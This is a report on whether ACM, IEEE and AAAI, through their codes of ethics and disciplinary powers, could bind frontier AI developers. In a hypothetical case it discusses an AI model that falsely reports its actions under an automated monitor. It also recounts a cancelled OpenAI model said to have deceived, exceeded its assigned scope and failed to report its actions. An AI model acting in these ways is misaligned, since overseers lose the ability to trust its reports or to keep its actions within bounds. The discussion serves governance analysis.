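# Professional computing societies and the safety of frontier AI

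## What computing societies are and what it would take to bind an AI developer

A professional society is a voluntary association of people in one occupation that publishes research, holds conferences, sets ethical rules for its members and speaks for the field. Computing has two very large societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Both have their headquarters in the United States, but most of their members are elsewhere. The much smaller Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) serves AI researchers. Between them, the three societies have written codes of ethics, disciplined members, published technical standards, advised governments and occasionally defended engineers who reported a danger. Whether any of these powers could constrain the companies that build the most capable AI systems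 depends partly on what kind of bodies the societies are and partly on what makes a rule binding on a company.

### Three societies and how they run

ACM dates from 1947. Crick (2026), its secretary and treasurer since July 2026, quotes its figures for the 2025 financial year in *New role*: 103,009 members, more than half of them outside the US, 1,068 chapters, and 37 special interest groups, each covering a subject. Its 250 or so conferences and workshops a year draw over 75,000 people. The special interest group for AI had 1,207 members in June 2024 by ACM's count, compared with 5,067 in the group for human–computer interaction. These counts are a poor guide to how many ACM members work on AI, since joining a group is optional and costs extra.

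ACM gets most of its money from selling services, largely publishing and conferences. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Association For Computing Machinery Inc* show revenue of $88.3 million in the year to June 2024, with 84.6 per cent of it under "program services", the tax form's heading for what a charity earns by doing its work. Crick puts annual revenue "comfortably in nine figures", which would mean more than $100 million, so either revenue was much higher in 2025 or the phrase is imprecise. ACM also had net assets of $182 million in 2024, about two years' spending.

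Volunteers govern ACM. Its highest authority is a Council of 16 members, five of whom form an Executive Committee, according to ACM's *About Governance*. The president, vice president and secretary/treasurer are elected for two-year terms. Under the *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery*, a candidate whom the nominating committee passed over can get on the ballot with signatures from one per cent of the members, currently about a thousand people. The bylaws also provide for petitions and member votes on "questions of importance", which include ACM's policies and public positions. A group of members could therefore try to commit ACM to a position on AI that its officers had not chosen. Volunteers also serve on ACM's committees, including the Committee on Professional Ethics (the ACM ethics committee), which interprets the code of ethics and judges complaints.

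The chief executive is an employee who works under the Executive Committee and has no vote. In the year to June 2024, ACM paid its chief executive $674,122 and its president nothing. Alison Derbenwick Miller, until then a volunteer co-chair of the Education Board, became chief executive on 3 August 2026 (ACM, 2026).

IEEE took its present form in 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers. It covers electrical engineering and electronics as well as computing, and has about five times ACM's membership. IEEE reports over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, with more than 69 per cent of members outside the US. Membership passed 500,000 for the first time in 2025, according to a year-end letter from Kathleen Kramer, then its president (IEEE, 2025). Each president chairs the Board of Directors for only one year, between a year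 as president-elect and a year as past president.

*Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Inc*, a summary by the charity-data company Impala, lists IEEE's 2024 revenue as $714.1 million and its expenses as $600.1 million. In *IEEE Update*, Lorne (2025) told a regional meeting that IEEE's own December 2024 forecast put revenue at $639.5 million. The higher figure may include investment gains that an operating forecast leaves out. On either figure, IEEE takes in at least seven times as much as ACM.

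AAAI is tiny by comparison, with revenue of $5.07 million in 2024, nine-tenths of it from program services, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Association For The Advancement Of Artificial Intelligence*. It began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated mission is now to "advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society". Its influence in the field comes from its annual conference, which brought 10,000 people to Singapore in 2026, according to *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), Association Adviser's interview with AAAI's executive director. Academics run AAAI. Of the twelve councilors it lists beside its officers, ten name a university as their employer and two name IBM Research. None names OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although one of the academics, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board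 of directors in 2024.

Membership in these societies is voluntary. To become a professional member of ACM, a candidate needs a bachelor's degree or two years' full-time experience, must "subscribe to the purposes of ACM", and pays annual dues. Membership lapses if the dues are still unpaid 15 days after they fall due. Nobody needs to be a member to write software, train a model or run a company. ACM also has institutional members, but the bylaws give an institution little beyond publications and the right to nominate one person as a member. The bylaws require a commitment to ethical conduct from both members and people who accept ACM awards, so ACM's code covers a few eminent researchers whether or not they pay dues.

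### Boards, trade associations, unions and standards bodies

Several other kinds of organisation look like professional societies from a distance and have quite different powers.

A state licensing board, such as the Medical Board of California, is part of the government. The governor appoints most of the California board's members, a statute sets out its powers, and nobody may practise medicine in the state without a licence, which is the state's permission to do that kind of work. Doctors also have voluntary societies, such as the American Medical Association, which can expel a surgeon but cannot stop them from operating, as the board can. Certification falls between society membership and a licence. It is a voluntary attestation that a person, product or organisation meets stated requirements, and working without it is legal.

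Trade associations have companies as members rather than individuals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. Such a body includes the decision-makers, whom a professional society usually lacks, but it answers to the firms it would have to restrain. The two kinds of organisation also differ in purpose under American tax law. ACM, IEEE and AAAI are all charities. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology* lists that group, another technology trade association, as a business league, which exists to improve business conditions and whose donors get no tax deduction.

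A trade union represents employees against their employer over pay, conditions and sometimes the uses of their work. Staff at Google's parent company formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Unions can bargain and strike, but a professional society is badly placed to do either because its members include both managers and the engineers who report to them.

A pure standards body does little besides publish standards, which are documents that set requirements or recommended practice after a formal consensus process. One example is the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes, one for each country. It leaves enforcement to laws and contracts. IEEE is a society of individuals that also runs a large standards programme.

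### The developers and the norms in question

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. A frontier AI safety norm is a shared rule about how such companies test, secure, release or withhold their most capable models.

One norm of this kind would require developers to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, for instance by measuring how much it helps an untrained person make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A second would set how well developers must protect a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who copies the file has the model. The norm might require enough security to keep out a criminal gang, or enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which is far more expensive.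 A third would require a developer to withhold a model if its test results crossed a threshold that the developer had set before testing began.

Frontier developers have published their own policies along these lines, but a company can rewrite its policy when it becomes inconvenient. A shared norm is harder to drop because others expect the company to keep to it.

### Five conditions, and a surgeon

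A rule must meet five conditions to bind a developer rather than merely advise it. It must be definite enough that two informed people would mostly agree on whether particular conduct breached it. It must apply to those who actually make the decision. Someone must be able to detect breaches. The sanction must leave the offender worse off, preferably by more than compliance would have. Finally, whoever imposes the sanction must have the legal authority to do so, and the sanction must hold up in court.

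A surgeon in California who operates while drunk can lose their licence. State law treats drinking to a degree that endangers patients as unprofessional conduct, and a blood test settles most arguments about the facts. The surgeon chose to operate, so a rule for surgeons applies to the person who made the decision. Other staff in the operating theatre witness what happens, and patients complain and sue. A hospital that suspends a surgeon's privileges for more than thirty days over professional conduct must report it to a national data bank, which other hospitals must check before they take the surgeon on. Losing the licence ends, or at least interrupts, a career that took more than a decade of training, and the surgeon can't easily avoid this by moving to another state, because the medical board there can see the record. The state medical board acts under a statute and after a hearing, and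 the surgeon can appeal to a court. Practising without a licence is a crime.

This is a strong arrangement and it still leaks, mostly at detection, since colleagues are often reluctant to report one another.

Suppose that a frontier developer releases a model without finishing its tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the engineer in charge of the tests belongs to ACM. The rule "test before release" is less definite than "do not operate drunk" because it leaves open which tests count, how hard the testers must try, and whether giving access to a few chosen customers is already a release. The chief executive, not the engineer, decided to release the model, perhaps with the board's approval, and may not belong to any society. The tests ran on the company's own computers, so outsiders know only what the company publishes or its staff disclose, unless it let independent evaluators in. If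 ACM expelled the engineer, the engineer would lose a membership and some reputation but keep the job. The law gives a private society wide freedom over its own membership, but antitrust law limits what it may arrange among competing companies.

Reach looks like the hardest of these gaps to close. A surgeon both holds the licence and makes the dangerous decision, but in a large company different people fill those roles, and the society's members are mostly in the junior one. The other gaps vary with which power a society uses. A technical standard can be very precise and still have no sanction behind it. Expulsion is a sanction of a sort, but it applies only to people who chose to join.

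### Binding a person, binding a company, changing what is normal

Influence over a developer can mean several things, and arguments about the societies often slide from one to another.

Binding a person means making an individual answer for their own conduct, as a medical board does with a surgeon. Binding a company means making the organisation itself answer, whoever inside it was at fault. An aviation regulator does this when it grounds an airline's fleet, even if every pilot behaved perfectly. Rules that bind people can also come to bind companies. A hospital cannot perform operations without licensed surgeons, so it has to care about what could make them lose their licences. An AI developer would be in a similar position if the law required a licensed engineer to sign off on a model before its release. No computing society can create that requirement alone, because only a state can make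 unlicensed work unlawful.

A field can change what it regards as normal without licensing or legislation. In computer security, for example, researchers who find a flaw in a product commonly tell the manufacturer privately, allow time for a repair, and only then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, adopted a fixed limit of 90 days in 2014, and many others use a similar limit. No board licenses these researchers, and in most cases no law sets the interval. They follow the custom because their peers can see who breaks it and because waiting three months is a small burden.

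Professional societies are better equipped for this kind of influence than for the other two. ACM's Education Board develops curricula for every level of computing education, which can shape the training of students who never join. AAAI's conferences receive tens of thousands of papers, according to Association Adviser's interview. The reviewers who accept or reject them help decide what counts as competent work, including how thoroughly an author should test a system and report its risks. A society could make pre-release testing seem as ordinary as peer review without disciplining any engineer or company.

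Custom holds best where compliance requires little sacrifice and breaches are visible, but a developer that withholds a finished model gives up revenue while its rivals sell theirs. A society's influence through custom is also hard to trace. If every frontier developer tests for dangerous capabilities, the reason might be a society's guidance, but it might equally be government pressure, fear of lawsuits, or the staff's convictions. Good evidence of a society's influence would be that practice changed after it acted, and changed more among the people it reached than among others.

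## What the codes of ethics ask and whether they change conduct

A code of ethics is a society's written statement of what its members owe the public, their employers and one another. On paper, it covers more people than any other power a society has, since ACM addresses its code to everyone who works in computing, including non-members. Over the past century, engineering and computing codes have shifted from loyalty to the client towards the safety of the public. ACM's code has also become less like a rulebook, which makes it hard to apply to a decision about a particular AI model.

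### From the client's interest to the public good

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one of IEEE's two parent bodies, adopted a code in 1912 that made protecting the client's or employer's interests an engineer's first professional obligation. IEEE's 1974 code added a duty to the community, which required members to protect the safety, health and welfare of the public and speak out against abuses in these areas. In 1972, San Francisco's new rapid-transit system had dismissed three engineers who raised concerns about its automatic train controls, and the case made many engineers want a written duty they could cite when they objected to a dangerous design.

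IEEE cut its code of ethics to ten short commitments in 1990. One required engineers to make decisions "consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare. In 2017, IEEE changed the wording to require members to hold these "paramount", as most American engineering codes already did. The new wording requires members to put safety first when it conflicts with an employer's wishes. IEEE's 2020 revision kept that wording, added a duty to protect privacy, gave harassment and discrimination their own section, and barred members from retaliating against anyone who reports a violation.

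ACM started later and changed its approach more sharply. Its 1966 guidelines were brief and advisory. The 1972 code followed the format of the American Bar Association's code for lawyers, with disciplinary rules listed under broad canons, and members who broke the rules could lose their membership. According to Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, professional associations had long written codes this way, partly to establish their status as professions and partly to convince the public that they could regulate themselves. The format did not work well at ACM. The drafters of the 1992 code explained a year later that societies had struggled to run ethics reviews and had come to see that self-regulation depends mostly on members' own commitment. They replaced the disciplinary rules with 24 "imperatives", each phrased as a personal responsibility and followed by an explanation.

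In 1999 ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE's branch for computing, approved a detailed code for a narrower group, software engineers. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* was part of an effort to make software engineering a recognised profession, and the two societies approved it as the standard for teaching and practising in the field. The full version has eight principles and about eighty specific clauses. According to the preamble, aspirations can become "high sounding but empty" without such details. Under one clause, engineers may approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests.

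ACM did not revise its general code until 2018, after two years of consultation. In announcing the revision, ACM (2018) explained that computing had by then spread into almost every part of life. The drafters wrote in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that they replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because they wanted to guide people's thinking rather than give them rigid rules. They also made clear that everything in the code except a short section on compliance applies to non-members too.

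Many commenters asked for clear, specific definitions of terms such as "harm" and "public good". The drafters refused, arguing that social values change and that a competent professional should be able to think such terms through. They also turned down requests for principles specific to AI, arguing that the general principles would cover it and that ACM could update supporting materials much more easily than the code itself.

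AAAI adopted ACM's code almost word for word in January 2019, mostly replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". One of the few substantive changes weakened the rule on personal information. ACM permits its use only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas AAAI asks members to follow the applicable laws and regulations, which are permissive in some countries. AAAI added nothing about the risks of advanced AI.

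### The clauses that bear on frontier AI

In clause 1.2 ("Avoid harm") of its code, ACM (2018) defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Under the clause, professionals should follow generally accepted best practices and are obliged to report any signs of risks in a system that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing to curtail or mitigate the risks, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because misguided reports can also do harm.

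An earlier draft had limited the reporting duty to risks of "serious personal or social harm". The drafters dropped this limit in the next version without a note explaining why, as ACM's side-by-side comparison of the two drafts shows. Nearly all software carries some risk of harm, so an engineer who took the final wording literally would have to report risks in nearly every system. In the same round, they also required anyone who intentionally builds harm into a system to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. According to a footnote, they wanted to make clear that the code does not prohibit work in the defence industry.

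Clause 2.5 requires thorough evaluations of computer systems, including their possible risks. Although the drafters were reluctant to single out technologies, it calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. It says that any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Frontier models fit this description well, since their developers regularly discover abilities and faults they did not foresee.

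Clause 3.7 concerns systems that become part of the infrastructure of society. Leaders of the organisations that build them must set fair policies on access and monitor how far society has come to depend on these systems. A model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day qualifies. The clause ends with the unusual requirement that, where no appropriate standards of care exist, "computing professionals have a duty to ensure they are developed". This is the closest ACM comes to requiring a frontier AI safety norm, but the duty falls on the whole profession and has no deadline, so it is hard to show that any one person has breached it.

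IEEE's code is much shorter. Members agree to hold public safety paramount and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", but the code does not specify to whom.

### A hard case: a deceptive model for internal use

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer, who belongs to both ACM and IEEE, tests a new model on simulated office tasks. In 6 per cent of runs, the model gives a false account of what it did, compared with 2 per cent for its predecessor. Managers want the company's engineers to start using the model next week to write code, including code for training later models. An automated monitor will check its work, and customers will not have access to the model.

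The codes settle part of this. Under clauses 1.3 and 2.5 of the ACM code, the researcher must give the full result to the people making the decision and may not soften it to please them. Clause 3.1 requires the managers to consider the public good explicitly. A researcher who hid the result would breach the code on any reading, and so would a manager who asked them to.

It is much less clear whether the company may deploy the model. Clause 2.5 offers a choice between frequent reassessment and not deploying. A permissive reader would argue that the managers have chosen reassessment, since the monitor will check the model constantly. A strict reader would reply that reassessment works only if tests reveal how the model really behaves, and a model that deceives more often may also mislead its testers. If it does, the company cannot rely on reassessment and should not deploy.

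These readers could also disagree about whether the clause applies at all. "Deployed" often means released to customers, and here the only users are staff. But a model that writes a company's code could introduce a flaw that later reaches the public, and the clause has no exception for internal use. Applying the clause to internal use fits its purpose better, though the wording does not require it.

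If the managers go ahead, the researcher has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. Clause 1.2 allows for whistleblowing when leaders do not act to mitigate a risk, but these managers have installed a monitor, which could count as mitigation. Clause 1.7 permits disclosing confidential information to "appropriate authorities" if it is evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's rules or the code. The researcher's right to disclose the test results may therefore depend on whether the launch breaches clause 2.5, which the two readers dispute.

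IEEE's code does not settle the disagreement. It holds safety paramount, so a danger to the public outweighs the managers' schedule, but members still have to judge how likely and how serious a danger must be before it counts. The permissive reader can accept that ranking and still deny that a few false reports, caught by a monitor, endanger the public.

ACM's worked examples show how much its code leaves to judgement. In one, a security team writes a worm, a self-spreading program, to destroy the servers of a web host that shelters criminals. The ethics committee's analysis finds the attack consistent with the code, provided that the team first tries other approaches and takes precautions to protect the host's innocent customers. In the real 2008 incident behind the example, the host's internet provider disconnected it. Since "Avoid harm" can permit such an attack, it can probably also permit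 a monitored internal launch.

To settle the researcher's case, a clause would have to define deployment, fix a test and a threshold, and identify who must agree before the launch goes ahead. For example:

> If a model deceives more often than its predecessor on a test chosen before training ended, no member shall approve its use by staff or customers outside an isolated test environment until reviewers independent of the project have confirmed in writing that the safeguards are adequate.

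Two informed people would mostly agree on whether someone had broken that rule, although they might still argue about the word "adequate". But a developer could choose an easy test, a model only slightly better than a very deceptive predecessor would pass, and researchers might abandon the measure within a year. ACM had good reason to keep this sort of detail out of the 2018 code, which it revises every few decades. It could go in a technical standard instead, and clause 1.2 would then cover it as accepted best practice.

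OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 over GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled the release it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

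None of these accounts credits a professional code. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* attributes the decision to "the company's" safety and alignment standards, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, also traces it to internal testing. This is only weak evidence that the codes had no influence, because a company has little reason to mention a society's code even if its staff take it seriously. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said that development should be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users, which suggests agreement with the strict reader's view that internal use counts.

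### The ethics committee's work on AI

Any ACM guidance on cases like this would probably start with its ethics committee, which also recommends updates to the code. In the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for the year to June 2024, the committee's chair, Marty Wolf, listed several pieces of work on AI. One was an "exploration of the role of the Code in AI Ethics", which began in June 2023 and had spent its entire budget of $5,000, a small sum for a society of ACM's size. Committee members were also working with UNESCO on using the code in a framework for AI accountability, and had written an opinion article on AI ethics for a compliance association.

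The committee had 21 volunteer members at the time. As far as Wolf knew, only four were from industry, so few members had first-hand knowledge of how a company decides to launch a frontier model. The report lists one dated meeting in the year, plus "dozens" devoted to investigating and judging complaints, which leaves little time for writing guidance on such models.

The exploration's main public product was probably *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, a conference paper that its two leaders presented in March 2024 (Gotterbarn and Wolf, 2024). Some philosophers worry that when an AI system makes a harmful decision, no human may be responsible for it. Gotterbarn and Wolf reply that this debate dwells too much on whom to blame afterwards. They argue that computing professionals have a "positive responsibility" to prevent foreseeable harm, and that they can meet it when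 they design the system.

Gotterbarn and Wolf describe police intelligence systems that one of them had worked on, whose designers attached a reliability tag to every piece of data and kept logs that tied each change to a user. These practices are sensible for a system whose parts the designers specify. They help less with a large model whose deceptive behaviour emerged in training without anyone designing it. Gotterbarn and Wolf also observe that corporate interests diverge further from the public good over AI than in earlier controversies about software. This counts against relying on developers' own reflection, which is mostly what the code of ethics offers.

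Wolf also reports that the committee stood "ready to lead and assist" a presidential task force on the code. If the task force recommended a revision, ACM could reconsider its decision to leave out principles on AI. As of December 2026, neither a task force report nor a revised code appears to have come out. In October 2025, the committee's page on ACM's website still listed nothing newer than two 2024 conference papers among its recent activities, one of them the paper on the responsibility gap. Work may be continuing in private, since the last revision took two years even with a dedicated team.

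### Experiments on codes and oaths

A sharper clause would help only if people acted on it. The best-known test of whether they do is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and paid a survey firm to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, many based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

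Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any scenario, for students or for professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at it did not change the result. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software recognised official tests and cut pollution only while they ran. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software of this kind, as were 21 of the 56 who had not, or two in five overall. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that a code will stop engineers from gaming a safety test.

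The experiment has weaknesses, several of which McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. It measured what people said they would do, and real dilemmas seldom have only two options. The comparison group had also just been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM code adds anything to a general reminder and could not show whether the code has more effect than no reminder at all.

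The small sample is a more serious problem. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a given scenario, and correcting for 11 scenarios makes the detectable gap larger still. On the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular action, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. Among students, the figures were 79 and 68 per cent. These differences may well be due to chance, since similar gaps appear on other scenarios, but the study was too small to tell. Emerson Murphy-Hill worded the finding carefully, telling his university's news service that the team was "unable to find any effect" (NC State, 2018).

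Of the earlier experiments on codes in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues adapted their method from one of those two, a study of business students. In their own study, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story was willing to write the cheating software, and they suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases might work better than a code. But those students may have differed from their classmates in other ways, so the suggestion still needs testing.

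Nobody appears to have published a replication with software developers. Later writers cite the original study, sometimes for broader claims than it can support. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it as part of an argument that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites it among evidence that industry has not really adopted ethical guidelines for AI. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, offers a possible explanation, drawing on earlier research to argue that codes such as ACM's often lack guidance people can act on. This matches the researcher's difficulty with clause 2.5.

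A much larger experiment on honesty oaths gives some idea of how big an effect to expect from words alone. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała, Elbæk and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Some players took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Neither laypeople nor experts correctly predicted which oaths would be most effective, although the experts came closer.

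If the ACM code changed developers' choices as much as the most effective of these oaths did, an experiment would need about 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. McNamara and colleagues had about 50 professionals in each group. Their result makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

Other oath experiments suggest caution about expecting even a modest effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports studies in which oaths reduced cheating slightly on average but increased it in one case, and notes that earlier research had often found no benefit, especially outside the laboratory. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath cut the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. The oath reduced lies told at the other player's expense much more than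 lies that benefited both players. Playing down a worrying test result can look like a harmless lie of the second kind to those involved, because the team and the managers both gain and the people at risk are elsewhere.

Conditions in the tax game also favoured the oath more than those of a launch decision would. Players knew exactly what honesty required, decided alone, and had taken the oath moments before. An ACM member facing a launch decision may have accepted the code decades earlier, on joining, and must work out what it requires in an ambiguous case while colleagues wait. The ethics committee encourages teachers to promote the Pledge of the Computing Professional, but students take it around graduation, long before most of them will face such a decision.

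A closer equivalent would be a short statement that a researcher signs just before a launch, confirming that they have run the agreed tests and reported every result. A society could draft one without revising its code, and the oath experiments give some reason to expect that it would make researchers slightly more candid. The British Psychological Society's Research Digest quotes Zickfeld and colleagues describing oaths as an inexpensive way to curb dishonesty, while accepting that audits and punishment might also work in some settings. In the hard case, though, the researcher was already candid, and the managers who wanted to launch the model would not have had to sign.

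## Complaints, expulsion and bans from publishing

A code of ethics that persuades few people could still constrain them if breaking it brought serious penalties. ACM and IEEE can both reprimand, suspend or expel members, and both can bar people from their journals and conferences. They mostly use these powers against misconduct within their own activities, such as plagiarism, corrupted peer review and harassment. Neither appears to have publicly disciplined anyone for releasing a dangerous product.

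### How ACM handles a complaint

ACM finished revising its enforcement policy in March 2024. The 2022 version describes the process in the most detail, but ACM's later documents show that the final stages have since changed.

Under ACM's 2022 policy, people could complain only about members of ACM or of its special interest groups. A complaint had to identify the clauses at issue and the facts behind the allegation, and normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ACM ethics committee could accept a late complaint, or open a case without any complaint.

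The chair then decided, at their "sole discretion", whether ACM would pursue the matter. ACM usually did not pursue complaints that contained too few facts or were made in bad faith. The chair and the chief executive could also decline a case if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it, or if a court or government was already dealing with it.

If the case went ahead, ACM could offer the member a confidential settlement. Without a settlement, staff or committee members carried out a preliminary inquiry, which ACM tried to complete within six months. They could interview the two sides and any witnesses, read any documents they were given, and consult experts. ACM is a private body, so it could not compel anyone to answer. The chair, after consulting the chief executive, decided whether the member had violated the code and recommended a sanction. The mildest was a letter of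 admonishment. Others included counselling, community service, suspension, expulsion, and bans on attending conferences, volunteering or publishing.

A member who rejected the recommendation could get a hearing before ACM's Council, or before three randomly chosen Council members if ACM offered this and the member agreed. The full Council voted by secret ballot on whether the violation had more likely than not occurred, and whether it showed a lack of integrity or gave some other good reason to act. A finding against the member needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, which would be 12 of the present 16. The president did not vote, in order to decide any appeal, so four dissenters could block a finding. The member had 30 days to appeal.

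Subcommittees of the ethics committee now "investigate and decide" complaints, according to Wolf's report for the year to June 2024. An Appeals Committee has taken over the president's role. ACM still allows 30 days for an appeal, which must contain new material or other substantive information that might change the outcome. The Appeals Committee's decision is final. ACM's description of appeals mentions a "decision subcommittee" but not the Council, and its public documents don't make clear whether an expulsion still requires a Council vote. If it doesn't, a few volunteers can now expel a member, which once required 12 votes.

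The ethics committee has also explored applying the code to non-members. Wolf lists this work as starting in June 2023 and still continuing a year later, with its $5,000 budget spent.

### What people complain about

A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM reported that ACM had received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics since 2018. Of these, 2 to 5 a year were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received another 10 to 15 complaints a year under its separate policy against harassment. It has over 100,000 members, so it was investigating at most about one member in 20,000 under the code each year.

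ACM's publications arm handles many more complaints, through an Ethics and Plagiarism Committee that is separate from the ACM ethics committee. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 376 complaints for the fiscal years 2017 to 2025. ACM dismissed 95 as out of scope or lacking evidence, upheld 115 of the 183 it decided (63 per cent), and had not yet resolved the other 98. The 2023 article gave a figure of about 100 publication complaints a year, but the published table shows no more than 82 in any year. The article may have counted enquiries that did not become formal cases.

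Most of these cases are about credit for academic work. Of the 82 complaints in fiscal 2025, 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review. Three alleged falsified research or other research misconduct. The longest ban among ACM's published examples was 25 years, for someone involved in a scheme by conference organisers to insert citations of their own work into other people's papers. The scheme and citation padding by several collaborators together affected more than 100 papers. In another case, students used generative AI to produce a list of references and did not check that they were real. ACM barred their professor for a year for failing to supervise them.

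ACM's best-known expulsion also concerned peer review, and it shows how much work a contested case can take. In June 2019, computer architecture researchers asked ACM and IEEE to investigate rumours about that year's International Symposium on Computer Architecture. Two early inquiries found no tangible evidence. In January 2020, an anonymous blogger posted confidential details of submissions and reviews, which gave ACM its first verifiable proof of a breach.

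ACM hired a law firm and forensic investigators. They contacted about 75 members of the programme committee, interviewed roughly 20 people and examined several devices, spending over 800 hours, according to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021). The heaviest penalty was a 15-year ban from publishing and reviewing.

In June 2021, the Council unanimously expelled Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, ACM found that Li had given a graduate student the names and scores of the paper's reviewers, had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post, and pressed the student to publish despite the student's doubts about the results. Li may not publish with ACM until 2036.

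Li lost his job before ACM expelled him. He agreed to leave the University of Florida shortly after an outside investigation confirmed academic misconduct, according to Times Higher Education's *Florida professor quits after graduate assistant’s suicide* (2021). Universities have reason to act on misconduct findings because they depend on honest research. An AI company that had wanted a release would have much less reason to punish the person who approved it.

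The evidence was also unusually accessible. Some of it was in conference software, and investigators could talk to reviewers in the field. Even so, ACM made no progress until someone leaked documents.

### IEEE's rules and its reporting line

IEEE's bylaws give it broad disciplinary powers on paper. Anyone may complain about a member, or about a non-member taking part in an IEEE activity, and a material violation of the code of ethics is grounds for discipline. Complainants have five years to file, counted from the incident or from when they could reasonably have discovered it. IEEE raised the limit from two years in 2021, according to its member magazine, The Institute (2021).

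IEEE's Ethics and Member Conduct Committee handles complaints. If it brings a case for a formal sanction, the president appoints a hearing board with the Board of Directors' agreement. Under the bylaws, two-thirds of the hearing board must find cause, and then two-thirds of the directors present must uphold the finding. The directors can reprimand members, strip them of a senior grade, suspend them or expel them. They may reduce the hearing board's recommended sanction but may not increase it.

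IEEE turns away most cases about its members' jobs at the start. Complaints go through a reporting line, and IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* excludes anything involving outside organisations, "including members' employers", and any "potential, hypothetical, or future issues". Membership alone does not give IEEE jurisdiction. In the line's FAQ, IEEE advises members who want help regarding their employers to "seek their own counsel or consult their employers", though consulting an employer may not help a member whose complaint is about that employer.

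This restriction has a long history. In ETHW's *First-Hand:Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, an IEEE member recalls finding a clause in the conduct committee's manual that kept the committee out of conflicts between employees and employers. The clause followed a ban on collective bargaining, and the member could not tell whether it applied only to union matters or also to professional ethics.

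The most important promise that IEEE's code requires of members is to hold public safety paramount in their work. Members do most of that work for employers, but IEEE accepts reports only about its own business and activities, so an engineer can break the promise without doing anything that IEEE will review.

IEEE may tell its members about an expulsion, suspension or reprimand, and may describe the circumstances, but its notices can be very brief. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* reports a five-year suspension for violating the part of the code that forbids harassment. It identifies the member, the rule and the sanction but doesn't describe the conduct. That is enough to warn conference organisers about a person, but if a notice about an AI release were as brief, other engineers would learn almost nothing about which conduct breaks the code.

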